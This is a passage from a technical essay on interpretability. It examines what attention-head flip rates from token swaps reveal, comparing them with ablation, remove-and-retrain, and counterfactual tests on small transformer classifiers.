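| 10 | 43% | 65% |
| 20 | 23% | 70% |
| 40 | 12% | 73% |
| No repeats | 0% | 76% |

These calculated rates can be checked against the flip rates that Varre and colleagues plot for the same three vocabulary sizes. If the values are equal, the calculated rates are also upper limits on the average flip rate. A donor's word that scores below the best remaining host word can't have more than half the attention weight, so making attention less concentrated can remove flips but not add them. A measured rate of 70% in a one-head classifier could therefore come from attention that is already about as concentrated as possible.

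A particular classifier's flip rate can be above or below these averages, since training leaves it with one fixed ranking of words. If every *animal* word outscores every *tool* word, swaps between those labels succeed in only one direction, and the rate is 50% however concentrated the attention is. If the top words of both labels outscore all the runners-up and appear only once in their sequences, the rate is 100%. Two classifiers with equally sharp attention could therefore have quite different flip rates because they rank words differently that never appeared together in a training sequence.

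## What does a high or a low flip rate show about a head?

Varre and colleagues compute a flip rate for each head, so a high rate looks like evidence that the head matters. That reading combines three separate claims:

1. Exchanging these two words changes the model's output.
2. The head's top-attended word has more influence than other words in the sequence.
3. The head carries that influence to the answer.

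Swapping the top-attended token directly tests whether that token affects the model's output. It tests whether the head ranks tokens by their influence only if the experimenter also swaps other tokens for comparison. It doesn't test whether the head carries that influence, because the whole model processes the altered sequence and the new token can affect every head and later layer.

### A head can score a flip without doing anything

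Suppose a classifier's class margin, the donor label's score minus the host label's, is the sum of its heads' outputs. The margin starts out negative, and a flip makes it positive. Each head attends to one position in the sequence. A working head contributes −1 if the word there belongs to the host's label and +1 if it belongs to the donor's.

Model X has two heads that attend to the same word. One works, while the other contributes nothing because its output weight is zero. Models Y and Z each have three working heads, which all attend to the same word in Y and to three different words in Z.

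| Model | Margin before the swap | Margin after the swap | Heads that score a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: one working head and one idle head, same word | −1 | +1 | both |
| Y: three working heads, same word | −3 | +3 | all three |
| Z: three working heads, three different words | −3 | −1 | none |

The idle head in model X has a flip rate of 100%. The procedure uses a head only to choose two words, based on its attention weights. Two heads that rank the same words first therefore lead to the same altered sequences and get the same flip rate, whatever they do with those words.

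Models Y and Z show that the flip rate can also differ between heads that contribute equally to the prediction. Each head supplies a third of the margin in both models, yet the flip rate is 100% in Y and 0% in Z. The only difference is that the heads all read the same word in Y but not in Z. The rate is high in Y because that word controls three heads at once. Changing only one head's output would move the margin from −3 to −1, which would not reverse the prediction.

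Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available interactions with a model can't distinguish. They compare them to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. If an experimenter can only change the input of model X, "the first head carries the word" and "the second head carries the word" belong to the same class. Testing more pairs of sequences would make the flip rate more precise, but it wouldn't separate the two hypotheses.

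Model X is an extreme case. A head whose output weight stayed at zero throughout training would not learn where to attend, so it would match the working head only by chance. Heads that attend to the same word but contribute very unequally are more plausible, especially if heads begin by learning the same signal, as in the model that Sagitova and colleagues analysed.

This difficulty arises when a model has more than one head. In the classifiers with one layer and one head, a word can affect the answer only through that head.

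### The same shift can flip one model and not another

The swaps shift the margin by 2 in both models X and Z. Model X's prediction flips because its margin started at −1, while model Z's doesn't because its margin started at −3. A flip therefore depends on both how much influence the word has and how far the prediction was from changing. Adding heads that read other words makes flips rarer without reducing any one word's effect.

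Measuring the margin could help show whether flip rates fall in larger models because the heads concentrate on different words, as in model Z, or because each head spreads its weight more evenly. Suppose three heads each attend equally to ten words, and one swap changes each head's output from −1 to −0.8. The margin then goes from −3 to −2.4. The flip rate is zero, as it is in model Z, but the margin shifts by 0.6 (20% of its starting value) instead of 2 (67%).

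Dividing the shift by the size of the starting margin is useful because raw margins aren't comparable between models. If we double every weight in the final layer, all the margins double, but the predictions and the ratio stay the same. With two labels, a prediction flips when the ratio is above 1. With four labels, the donor's label can overtake the host's while some other label wins, so an experimenter should record those cases separately.

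In the earlier example, putting *chisel* in place of *otter* moved the margin from −0.97 to −0.05, 95% of the way to a flip. The procedure counts this near miss as a failure, just like a swap that changes nothing.

Philosophers have met the same problem with causes that only make an effect more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a bomb that goes off if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks, and a dial that sets how many are enough. Someone turns the dial, which makes an explosion much more likely, and the bomb explodes. It might have exploded anyway, but turning the dial still seems to be a cause. David Lewis's later definition allows for this because it is based on whether the effect's chance would have been much lower without the cause.

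Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that a graded measure can still miss redundant causes. If a later layer kept the margin from going below −1, model Z's margin would be −1 before and after the swap, so even the margin would show no effect. Mueller thinks causes in neural networks more often add up, in which case each one has a measurable effect. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model.

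### Removing evidence and inserting it

A swap takes away a word that supports the host's label and adds one that supports the donor's. To find out which change matters, an experimenter can measure the margin with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. The table gives these margins for the two four-word sequences used earlier, in which *otter* has an attention score of 3, *chisel* has 2 and the other words have 1.

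| Change | *otter* enters the tool sequence | *chisel* enters the animal sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (the original sequence) | −0.94 | −0.97 |
| Remove the host's top word | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Insert the donor's top word | +0.12 | −0.57 |
| Both (the swap) | +0.41 | −0.05 |

Removing the host's top word alone has almost no effect. Inserting *otter* is enough to flip the tool sequence even with *chisel* still there. In the animal sequence, removing *otter* alone shifts the margin by 0.08 and inserting *chisel* alone shifts it by 0.40, but doing both shifts it by 0.92, more than the sum of the separate shifts. Removing *otter* helps mainly because *otter* drew attention weight away from *chisel*.

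Removal alone can't flip any prediction in this kind of classifier if each word supports only its own label, because all the remaining words still belong to the host's label. In the task that Varre and colleagues designed, a high flip rate therefore shows that one foreign word can flip the prediction, but not that the original prediction depended on its top-attended word.

A head can put all its weight on one word and still give the same answer when that word is deleted. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar case in its discussion of preemption. Two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The first assassin causes the death, but without that shot the second would have fired and killed the dictator anyway. In a one-hot head, *otter* gets all the weight and *heron* gets none. If *otter* is deleted, the weight moves to *heron*, which produces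 the same answer. If the head spreads its weight evenly, all the words contribute at once and the prediction doesn't depend on any single one. Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination.

Removing the word tests whether it was necessary for the prediction, and inserting the new word tests whether it is sufficient, given the rest of the host. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) interprets changes to a model's internal components in the same way. It treats a component as necessary if putting a corrupted value into a normal run reduces performance, and as sufficient if putting the normal value into a corrupted run restores it.

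Removal and insertion each miss some inputs, so Mueller recommends using both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes three ways in which inputs can combine: an AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs any one, and an ADDER sums their contributions. Removal finds every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate, while insertion does the reverse. Both find the inputs to an ADDER. The host's words act like inputs to an OR gate, since any one of them can support the right label, so removing one reveals little.

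These tests can also be expressed as rates. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect in a case where both were absent. An ordinary flip rate measures neither, because every trial changes two words. For a one-head classifier with winner-take-all attention and scores in random order, as in the earlier calculation, the rates would be quite different:

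- 0% for removing the host's top word, since only host words remain
- 50% for inserting the donor's top word, which must outscore the host's
- 76% for doing both

Deleting or adding a word would change the length of the sequence, and these classifiers were trained on only one length. To keep the length fixed, an experimenter can insert the donor's word in place of the host's least-attended word. For the removal test, the experimenter can replace the host's top-attended word with a second copy of its least-attended word. The result is an ordinary sequence with the host's label, because the training sequences presumably contained repeats and the model can't detect word order.

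### Which words to compare with

A high flip rate doesn't show that the head's ranking is informative, since swapping other words might have flipped the prediction just as often. Varre and colleagues describe no control swaps. The simplest control uses the same host and donor but swaps a random word from each.

We can calculate the expected flip rates for the winner-take-all classifier. If both words are chosen at random, the output flips if the new word has the highest score of the ten words now in the host, which has a probability of 1/10. If the donor's top word replaces a random host word, the output flips if the highest score among the donor's ten words and the host's remaining nine belongs to a donor word (10/19). If a random donor word replaces the host's top word, the output flips if the new word ranks first or second among itself and the host's original ten words (2/11).

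| Word removed from the host | Donor's top word inserted | Random donor word inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Host's top word | 76% | 18% |
| Random host word | 53% | 10% |

The gap between 76% and 10% would be good evidence that the head's ranking picks out influential words. Most of the gap comes from the choice of the inserted word. The ranking helps here because a word that attracts attention in one sequence tends to attract it in another. If the head attended equally to all ten words, all four rates would be zero, because one word can't outweigh the other nine.

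Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a similar control on older text classifiers with attention layers. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the decision changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. These were the results for one of their four datasets:

| | Removing the random item flips the decision | It doesn't |
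|---|---|---|
| Removing the top item flips the decision | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| It doesn't | 1.3% | 89.6% |

When removing only one of the two items changed the decision, it was the top item almost seven times as often as the random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that a document often contains several sentences that each reveal its topic, which would make this another example of the OR gate. They also found that removing the top item usually changed the model's output probabilities more than removing the random item did, but the difference was often close to zero even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher.

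Swapping the least-attended words is a stricter check. In the winner-take-all classifier, this swap flips the prediction only if every donor word outscores every host word, which happens in about one in 185,000 pairs. Frequent flips would mean that the head's attention weights don't capture all of the word's effect on the prediction. The word might have a very large value vector, another head might attend to it, or inserting any word from another input might change the prediction.

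Swapping the word that another head ranks first tests whether the result is specific to one head's ranking. When two heads rank the same words first, their swaps are identical, so their flip rates cannot differ. Only sequences where the heads rank different words first provide evidence, so an experimenter should report how many there are. Model X has no such sequences. In model Z the heads always rank different words first, but those words have equal influence, so this control would show no difference either.

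Model Z also shows why controls should record the margin. Suppose its sequences have ten words. A random swap then replaces one of the three attended words 30% of the time, so it shifts the margin by 0.6 on average. Swapping any head's top word shifts it by 2. The flip rate is zero in both conditions, so only the margin shows that the heads' rankings are informative.

Varre and colleagues report only the highest flip rate among all heads. For a model with eight heads, a fair control would also take the highest of eight flip rates, each from a separate random ranking.

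### Flips in the right direction

In a task with four labels, the undirected flip rate, which counts every change of prediction, would be higher than the directed rate, which counts only changes to the donor's label. If the swapped-in word merely disrupted the prediction, so that the model output one of the other three labels at random, a third of the changes would match the donor's label by chance. An undirected rate of 60% with a directed rate of 20% would therefore be no evidence that the word had pushed predictions toward the donor's label.

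*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that judge whether an image with text on it is harmful. It uses pairs in which changing the image or the text changes the correct answer. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model's prediction changes, and the correct flip rate is the share for which both predictions are right. The difference between the two rates is the share of pairs for which the model calls the harmful version benign and the benign version harmful.

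The flip rate can be much higher than the correct flip rate. On pairs that differed in the image, a new training method raised one model's flip rate from 18.5% to 30.9%, but its correct flip rate rose only from 16.3% to 20.6%, so about two thirds of the increase came from flips in the wrong direction. On pairs that differed in the text, the same model's two rates were almost identical before and after training.

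The correct flip rate is stricter than Varre and colleagues' count because it also requires the first prediction to be right. In the swap experiment, this would exclude a model that already predicted the donor's label before the swap.

### Words that matter together

Model Z flips if we exchange two of its attended words at once, since the margin goes from −3 to −1 to +1. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1 / (*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must change sides before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter's responsibility is 1. Each attended word in model Z has a responsibility of 1/2, while the single attended word in model Y has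 a responsibility of 1.

Heads with unequal outputs are more like voters who control blocks of votes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter with 8 votes and another with 3. If neither can split their votes, the smaller block never decides the result. Suppose one head contributes −8 and another −3, each from its own word. Exchanging the second head's word shifts the margin by 6, from −11 to −5, which doesn't flip the prediction. Exchanging the first head's word flips it whether or not we also exchange the second, so the second head's word never decides the outcome.

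The computation needed to test every combination grows quickly, since eight attended words have 255 non-empty subsets. Serrano and Smith instead removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. This also let them compare rankings, because a better ranking should flip the decision with fewer removals. For ten of the 16 models that processed words in context before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention weight in more than half of the test texts.

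Even a perfect ranking of individual tokens can lead to a poor set. Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, studied systems that save computation by letting a head attend to only a fixed number of earlier tokens. Such systems often score each token separately and keep those with the highest scores. Mirzanejad gave this method an ideal score, namely the exact change in the model's next-token probabilities when that token alone is deleted. In one constructed example, a head attends to four positions:

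| Position | Attention weight | Value | Rank by effect of deleting it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 2nd |
| 2 | 0.1 | −2 | 3rd |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 4th |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1st |

The head's full output is 2.15. If we keep only the two highest-ranked positions, 4 and 1, and rescale their weights to sum to one, the output is 3.07. Keeping positions 4 and 3 instead gives 2.21, which is much closer, even though position 3 has the smallest individual effect. This second pair also changes the model's predicted probabilities 133 times less, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the full set, the lower values at positions 2 and 3 offset the high value at position 1, so the output is too high when both are removed.

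Which of two tokens is better to keep can also depend on the other tokens kept. Suppose the full output is 0, the weights are equal and we have already kept a token with value −2. Adding a token with value +1 gives an average of −0.5, while adding one with value −1 gives −1.5. The first is closer to 0, so +1 is better. If the token we had kept had value +2, −1 would be better. Mirzanejad proves that such reversals are possible for any number of kept tokens greater than one.

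This also happens in trained models. Mirzanejad tested two heads in each of three small language models on 30 prompts, trying all 10,626 possible sets of four tokens from the 24 with the most attention. In 164 of the 180 cases, some other set reduced the KL divergence by at least 10% compared with the set chosen by individual scores. In a separate comparison on one of the models, choosing tokens by exact individual effect gave a better set than choosing by attention weight in 38 of 120 cases, an equal one in 34 and a worse one in 48. The absolute differences were small. The set chosen by individual scores changed the model's most likely next token in only 4 of the 180 cases, so counting only changed predictions would have missed almost all of the effect.

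## Does it matter that the swapped inputs are unlike the training data?

The four labels in the swap task have separate vocabularies, so no training sequence mixes words from two labels. Every swap between labels creates such a mixture, so the resulting input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike any in the training data. It also has no correct label, because the task has no rule for labeling mixtures, such as calling nine animal words and one tool word *animal* because most of the words are animals.

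Swapping tokens between inputs with the same label avoids this problem but can't flip the prediction. If we replace *otter* with another animal word, the result is an ordinary animal sequence, and an accurate classifier still predicts *animal*.

The swapped inputs are unlike the training data because Varre and colleagues deliberately designed the task so that any single word determines the label. A sequence with words from two labels would need both labels at once, so the training data can't include it.

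### Tasks in which a swap gives an ordinary input

When labels share a vocabulary, inputs that mix their words can be typical of the training data. Suppose there are two labels, and each word in an animal sequence has an 80% chance of being an animal word and a 20% chance of being a tool word, with the reverse for tool sequences. About 27% of ten-word animal sequences then contain exactly one tool word. The correct prediction for these sequences is still *animal*. Each word shifts the odds by a factor of 4, so nine animal words against one tool word give odds of 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, in favour of *animal*, and a prediction flipped by one swapped word would be an error.

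However, this task would also produce a different classifier. A head that attends to only one word would be right about 80% of the time, while a head that attends equally to all ten would be right about 98%. Training would therefore favor spreading the attention, and the test would no longer show what softmax does when the task favors neither concentrated nor spread attention.

Another option is to put one revealing word in each sequence and fill the rest with neutral words that occur with both labels, as in the task that Wu and colleagues analysed. Swapping the two revealing words gives two ordinary sequences with swapped labels, so a flip is the correct answer. But this task requires the head to concentrate on one word, so a high flip rate would show only that the classifier had learned the task.

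### Removing and retraining

The swap test needs unfamiliar inputs, so a flip may reflect how the classifier handles strange sequences and reveal little about what it uses on normal ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to a common test of explanations for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Experimenters replace the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important with a constant value, and they take a large fall in accuracy as evidence for the ranking. But accuracy could also fall because the classifier never trained on images altered this way.

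They showed how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information.

Their solution, remove and retrain (ROAR), alters both the training and the test images and trains a new classifier before measuring accuracy. They tested it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the 12 uninformative features were removed first, so the worst possible ranking seemed to identify important features. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

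The equations for this artificial data suggest another reading, that the original model used the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features share a large noise term, and the best linear model uses those 12 to cancel it, so replacing them with a constant damages the model. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four remaining features. The original test therefore shows which features this model needs, but retraining shows which ones the task requires. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one whose explanations they set out to evaluate.

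In the swap task, retraining after removing any one word would tell us almost nothing, because the other nine would still reveal the label. Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and here all ten words are redundant.

Retraining on the swapped sequences would be no better, because the experimenter would first have to label them, and the flip rate would depend on the label chosen. With the host's label, the classifier would learn to ignore a single swapped-in word, and the flip rate would fall towards zero. With the donor's label, the rate would rise as far as the architecture allowed.

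Later work has also found problems with ROAR on images. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps that explanation methods produced. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Scores seem to improve when the removed pixels form compact regions. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 28% after removing a random rectangle covering half of each image, but 71% after removing half the pixels at random.

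### Whose behaviour does the test measure?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of Hooker and colleagues' argument. They say that if a given trained model's prediction changes when an experimenter replaces some input features, the replacement clearly caused the change. Including the altered input in the training data would have produced a different model.

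They still object to unfamiliar inputs, for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but the model's response to an input unlike any in training depends heavily on its random starting weights and on design choices. In their example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and the experimenter explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token that never occurred in training. The explanation then depends on the model's response to the mask, which it did not learn from the data.

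Hase and colleagues address this by adding altered inputs to training. Each training batch contains the normal texts and a second copy with most of the words removed at random and the same labels. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. It also changed the results of the explanation tests. On a set of yes/no reading questions, they used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. The average reduction was 55.8 points for normally trained models and 31.6 for models also trained on incomplete texts.

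The same concern applies to the swap, because the relative scores of animal and tool words depend partly on the starting weights. This matters less for Varre and colleagues' purpose, because the architecture's influence is part of what they were measuring. The random seed still adds unwanted variation, which is a reason to average over several training runs. The concern is more serious if someone uses the flip rate to explain why one classifier labelled one normal sequence as *animal*.

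*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines importance scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a set of interventions and the model has trained on inputs altered in those ways. Because the model has not trained on swapped inputs, a high flip rate could not establish that attention weights are faithful in this sense, however well they predicted the flips.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs, which takes less compute than full retraining. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *ICE* that fine-tuning shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle altered inputs, while they want to know whether it is faithful for the model people actually use. The same choice arises with the swap. Since the flip rate is supposed to describe a particular trained classifier, there is a good case for leaving the classifier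 unchanged.

### Natural-looking replacements

Another approach keeps the same model and makes the altered inputs more natural. Basu and Chakraborty tested whether the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest preserved a prediction better than random sets of the same size. They tried both deleting the other words and replacing them with words from other texts. When they ranked words by attention, the choice between deletion and replacement changed whether there was positive evidence for the explanation in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task.

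The largest difference came from a Llama 3.2 model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its top-attended words beat 86.4% of the random sets with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the two methods gave 77.3% and 77.5%. Agreement between the methods is better evidence than either number alone, because deletion and replacement make inputs differ from the training data in different ways.

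The replacement method resembles the swap, except that Basu and Chakraborty want the new words to be uninformative, so they filter out words that indicate a label. The swap deliberately inserts a word that indicates another label.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) uses a second language model, an editor, to write the replacements. The editor learns to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. An explanation method picks the 10% of words it ranks as most important, and the editor rewrites them to suit another label. If the prediction doesn't flip, the editor rewrites 20%, and so on up to 50%. A better explanation should need fewer changes to flip the prediction.

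They also measured how unusual the altered texts were. They had a language model score 200 original film-review sentences for how likely it found them, and counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if it scored worse than about 99% of these. When they altered the words that one explanation method ranked highest, the results for a general-purpose model were:

| Treatment of the chosen words | Altered sentences out of distribution |
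|---|---|
| Rewritten by an editor (three editors) | 1.3% to 10.9% |
| Deleted | 32.8% |
| Hidden from attention | 62.6% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 93.3% |

For that model, the three editors largely agreed on which explanation methods were best, while the cruder replacements gave inconsistent rankings. For a version fine-tuned on the film reviews, no treatment put more than 2.3% of sentences out of distribution. The sentences may still have been odd, because the likelihood scores came from the model itself, and fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to odd text.

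An editor wouldn't help the swap test in its original task, because it would have to replace all ten words to turn an animal sequence into an ordinary tool sequence. Any accurate classifier's prediction would then flip, so the flip wouldn't show which word the classifier relied on. Editors are more useful in natural language, where changing one adjective can reverse the sentiment of a review and still leave a normal sentence.

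### Rules that the training data can't separate

The best argument for using unfamiliar inputs is that models can give the same answers on all normal inputs while using different rules. A classifier that spreads its attention evenly and one with winner-take-all attention both label every training sequence correctly, but their expected flip rates, calculated earlier, are zero and about 76% respectively.

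Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found differences like this in real training runs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nested rule, each closing parenthesis must also match an earlier opening one.

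| Example | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | yes |
| `()))` | false | false | yes |
| `())(` | true | false | no |

The models had one to three layers and two or four heads per layer. They also differed in random seed and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings of the unfamiliar kind, where the rules disagree. Sixty-six models followed the equal-count rule every time, and 28 gave the nested answer at least 90% of the time. Many of the others fell between these extremes.

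Another 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, followed neither rule. They classified an unfamiliar string as true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise. They can't have used this shortcut on normal strings, because it gets about half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect it is left over from an early stage of training and the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

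These 18 models are good evidence for the objection to unfamiliar inputs, because anyone who inferred their normal behaviour from the unfamiliar strings would have been wrong. But the same test set showed which rule many of the other models had learned, and no test on familiar strings could have shown that from the answers alone.

### A head can predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues also asked whether attention on normal strings could predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. They looked at attention from the token at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. A position violates nesting if the closing parentheses up to that point outnumber the opening ones, as at the third position of `())(`.

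They called a head hierarchical if its attention weights separated violating from non-violating positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Two types accounted for nearly all such heads:

- **Violation-detecting heads** consistently give more attention to violating positions.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to violating positions if the last position is itself a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't.

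Of the models with a hierarchical head, 81% had sign-matching heads, 9% had violation-detecting heads and 8% had both. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on normal strings gave the nested answer on most unfamiliar strings. The absence of a hierarchical head was less informative, because about a third of the models that mostly gave the nested answer had no such head.

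The researchers then ablated every head by making it attend equally to all the preceding tokens. Accuracy on normal strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on unfamiliar strings changed substantially. The effects on the two kinds of string had a correlation of 0.24, so a model that was barely affected on normal strings could still change greatly on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on normal strings would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

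The direction of the change depended on which type of head a model had on the unfamiliar strings. Models with violation-detecting heads followed the nested rule less often after the ablation, as expected if those heads helped to carry it out. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so these heads predicted the nested rule even though they suppressed it. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

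Heads could also change type between normal and unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on normal strings consistently attended to violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues grouped heads by their behaviour on normal strings, ablating either type tended to reduce use of the nested rule. The suppression appeared only when heads were grouped by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings.

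A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the main auxiliary is "does" but "doesn't" comes first. Models with an early head that attended to the main auxiliary were more likely to move "does". However, ablating these heads changed the average result by less than one percentage point, so there was no evidence that they carried out the rule.

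These heads resemble the idle head in model X, which picked out the influential word but contributed nothing. The sign-matching heads suggest that a head's output could even oppose the flip its ranking predicts.

Li and colleagues caution that they worked with small models and artificial tasks where they knew the possible rules in advance. For most language tasks, nobody has a short list of candidate rules or a set of inputs that separates them.

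### Predicting from normal inputs to shifted ones

Some internal features do keep their role when the inputs change. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would answer a question correctly. One of their five tasks asked whether an item's price lay between two limits. They knew from earlier work on normal questions where the model stored intermediate results, such as whether the price was below the upper limit.

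Their most successful method is a form of activation patching. It copies such a stored result from a new question into runs on questions the model had answered correctly. If the answers change as the stored result implies they should, the method predicts that the model will also get the new question right. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict correctness from the model's internal state at the last token of the question.

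The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one, so 0.5 is chance. On normal price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and the copying method 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627, but the copying method fell only to 0.856. Across all five tasks, the copying method predicted best in 8 of 10 shifted settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The exceptions were multiple-choice questions with new option symbols and longer prompts in a task about refusing certain questions.

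Huang and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with the parentheses experiment, where effects on normal inputs were a poor guide to effects on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues started with a specific account of how one model solved each task and checked whether that process still worked on each new question. Li and colleagues flattened all of a model's attention at once and measured the overall damage. A precise account of a mechanism may carry over to new inputs even when the size of an ablation effect doesn't.

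The shifted questions were also much less strange than the mixed sequences in the swap task, which have no correct answer. Changing a question's currency format leaves its correct answer the same. Huang and colleagues' success is therefore a reason to study mechanisms on normal inputs first, but it only weakly supports using a flip on a mixed sequence to infer those mechanisms.

### What a flip on a mixed input supports

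A flip shows that, in this mixture, one donor word outweighed the host's remaining words. Many flips support a claim about the rule the classifier follows on such mixtures. Hase and colleagues' reply to Hooker defends both claims, because they are about what the trained model does. Extending them to normal sequences takes more evidence, and how much depends on the architecture.

The inference from swapped inputs to normal ones is most direct for a classifier with one layer, one head, no LayerNorm and no MLP. Each word keeps the same attention score and value in any sequence, so the classifier has no separate way of handling strange inputs. We can measure how far the top word's score exceeds the others on normal sequences, and that lead also helps determine what happens in a mixed sequence. But we can't learn from normal sequences how animal words score relative to tool words.

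An MLP weakens this link. In a mixture, it receives a blend of animal and tool values that it never processed in training, and it could respond in ways that normal sequences would not reveal. Varre and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the MLP and LayerNorm, so comparing the classifiers' flip rates would help show how much these parts matter. With a second layer, attention scores also depend on the surrounding words, so a head's ranking on normal sequences may not hold after the swap.

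Swaps within a label can provide some of the missing evidence if the experimenter records the class margin. Suppose a winner-take-all head attends only to a word that contributes 3 to the margin, and the runner-up would contribute 2. Replacing the top word with a low-scoring animal word lowers the margin from 3 to 2, while replacing any other word with a low-scoring one changes nothing. In a head that attends evenly to ten words, each replacement shifts the margin by only a tenth of the difference between the old and new words' contributions. All of these sequences are ordinary inputs with a correct label, so if the top word controls the margin here as well, its influence isn't just due to strange inputs. But if all animal words contribute equally, these swaps leave the margin unchanged in both classifiers, and the classifiers' outputs can differ only on a mixed sequence.

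## How does the swap compare with ablating a head?

Researchers usually test a head by ablating it. They keep the input fixed, remove the head's contribution and see how the output changes, which tests whether the model needs that contribution on that input. The swap instead keeps every head in place and replaces one token in the input, to test whether the replacement changes the answer to another label.

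### Four kinds of ablation

Most kinds of ablation follow the same steps:

1. Run the model on an input and record the class margin.
2. Run it again on the same input, but replace the chosen head's output vector with another vector.
3. Let all later parts of the model respond as usual.
4. Compare the two margins.

The kinds differ in the replacement, and therefore in what the comparison tests.

| Kind | What replaces the head's output | What the model must do without |
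|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the head adds |
| Mean | The head's average output over many reference inputs | The part of its output that varies between inputs |
| Resample | The head's output on an unrelated input | The information it took from this input |
| Uniform attention | An equally weighted average of this input's values | The head's choice of tokens |

Uniform-attention ablation intervenes one step earlier than the others, by setting all *n* attention weights to 1/*n*. The head then averages the values as usual. If a causal mask hides later tokens, each position spreads its weight equally over itself and the tokens before it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) calls this procedure mean ablation, which can be confusing.

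*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) studies a small transformer that fills in missing numbers in a grid. Its error stayed level for thousands of training steps and then dropped suddenly. Making every head attend uniformly before the drop left the error on missing entries at 0.2236. After training, the same ablation raised the error from 0.0128 to 0.2183, almost back to its level before the drop. The model had therefore come to need its heads to attend to particular positions in order to fill in the missing numbers accurately.

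The four kinds of ablation give different results for the one-head, winner-take-all classifier whose expected flip rate was 76%. Zero and mean ablation cut the only route from the words to the answer, so the classifier gives every input the same label and is wrong on three quarters of them. Resample ablation makes it give the unrelated input's label. Uniform attention changes no predictions on ordinary sequences, because all ten words support the correct label.

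These results show that the classifier depends on the head but not on the head's preference for one word. The swap also shows that a single word from another input can determine the answer, which these results do not. Testing the parenthesis classifiers only on familiar strings would have missed a similar effect, since uniform attention hardly affected them there but changed their answers to unfamiliar strings.

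### An idle head and a shared word

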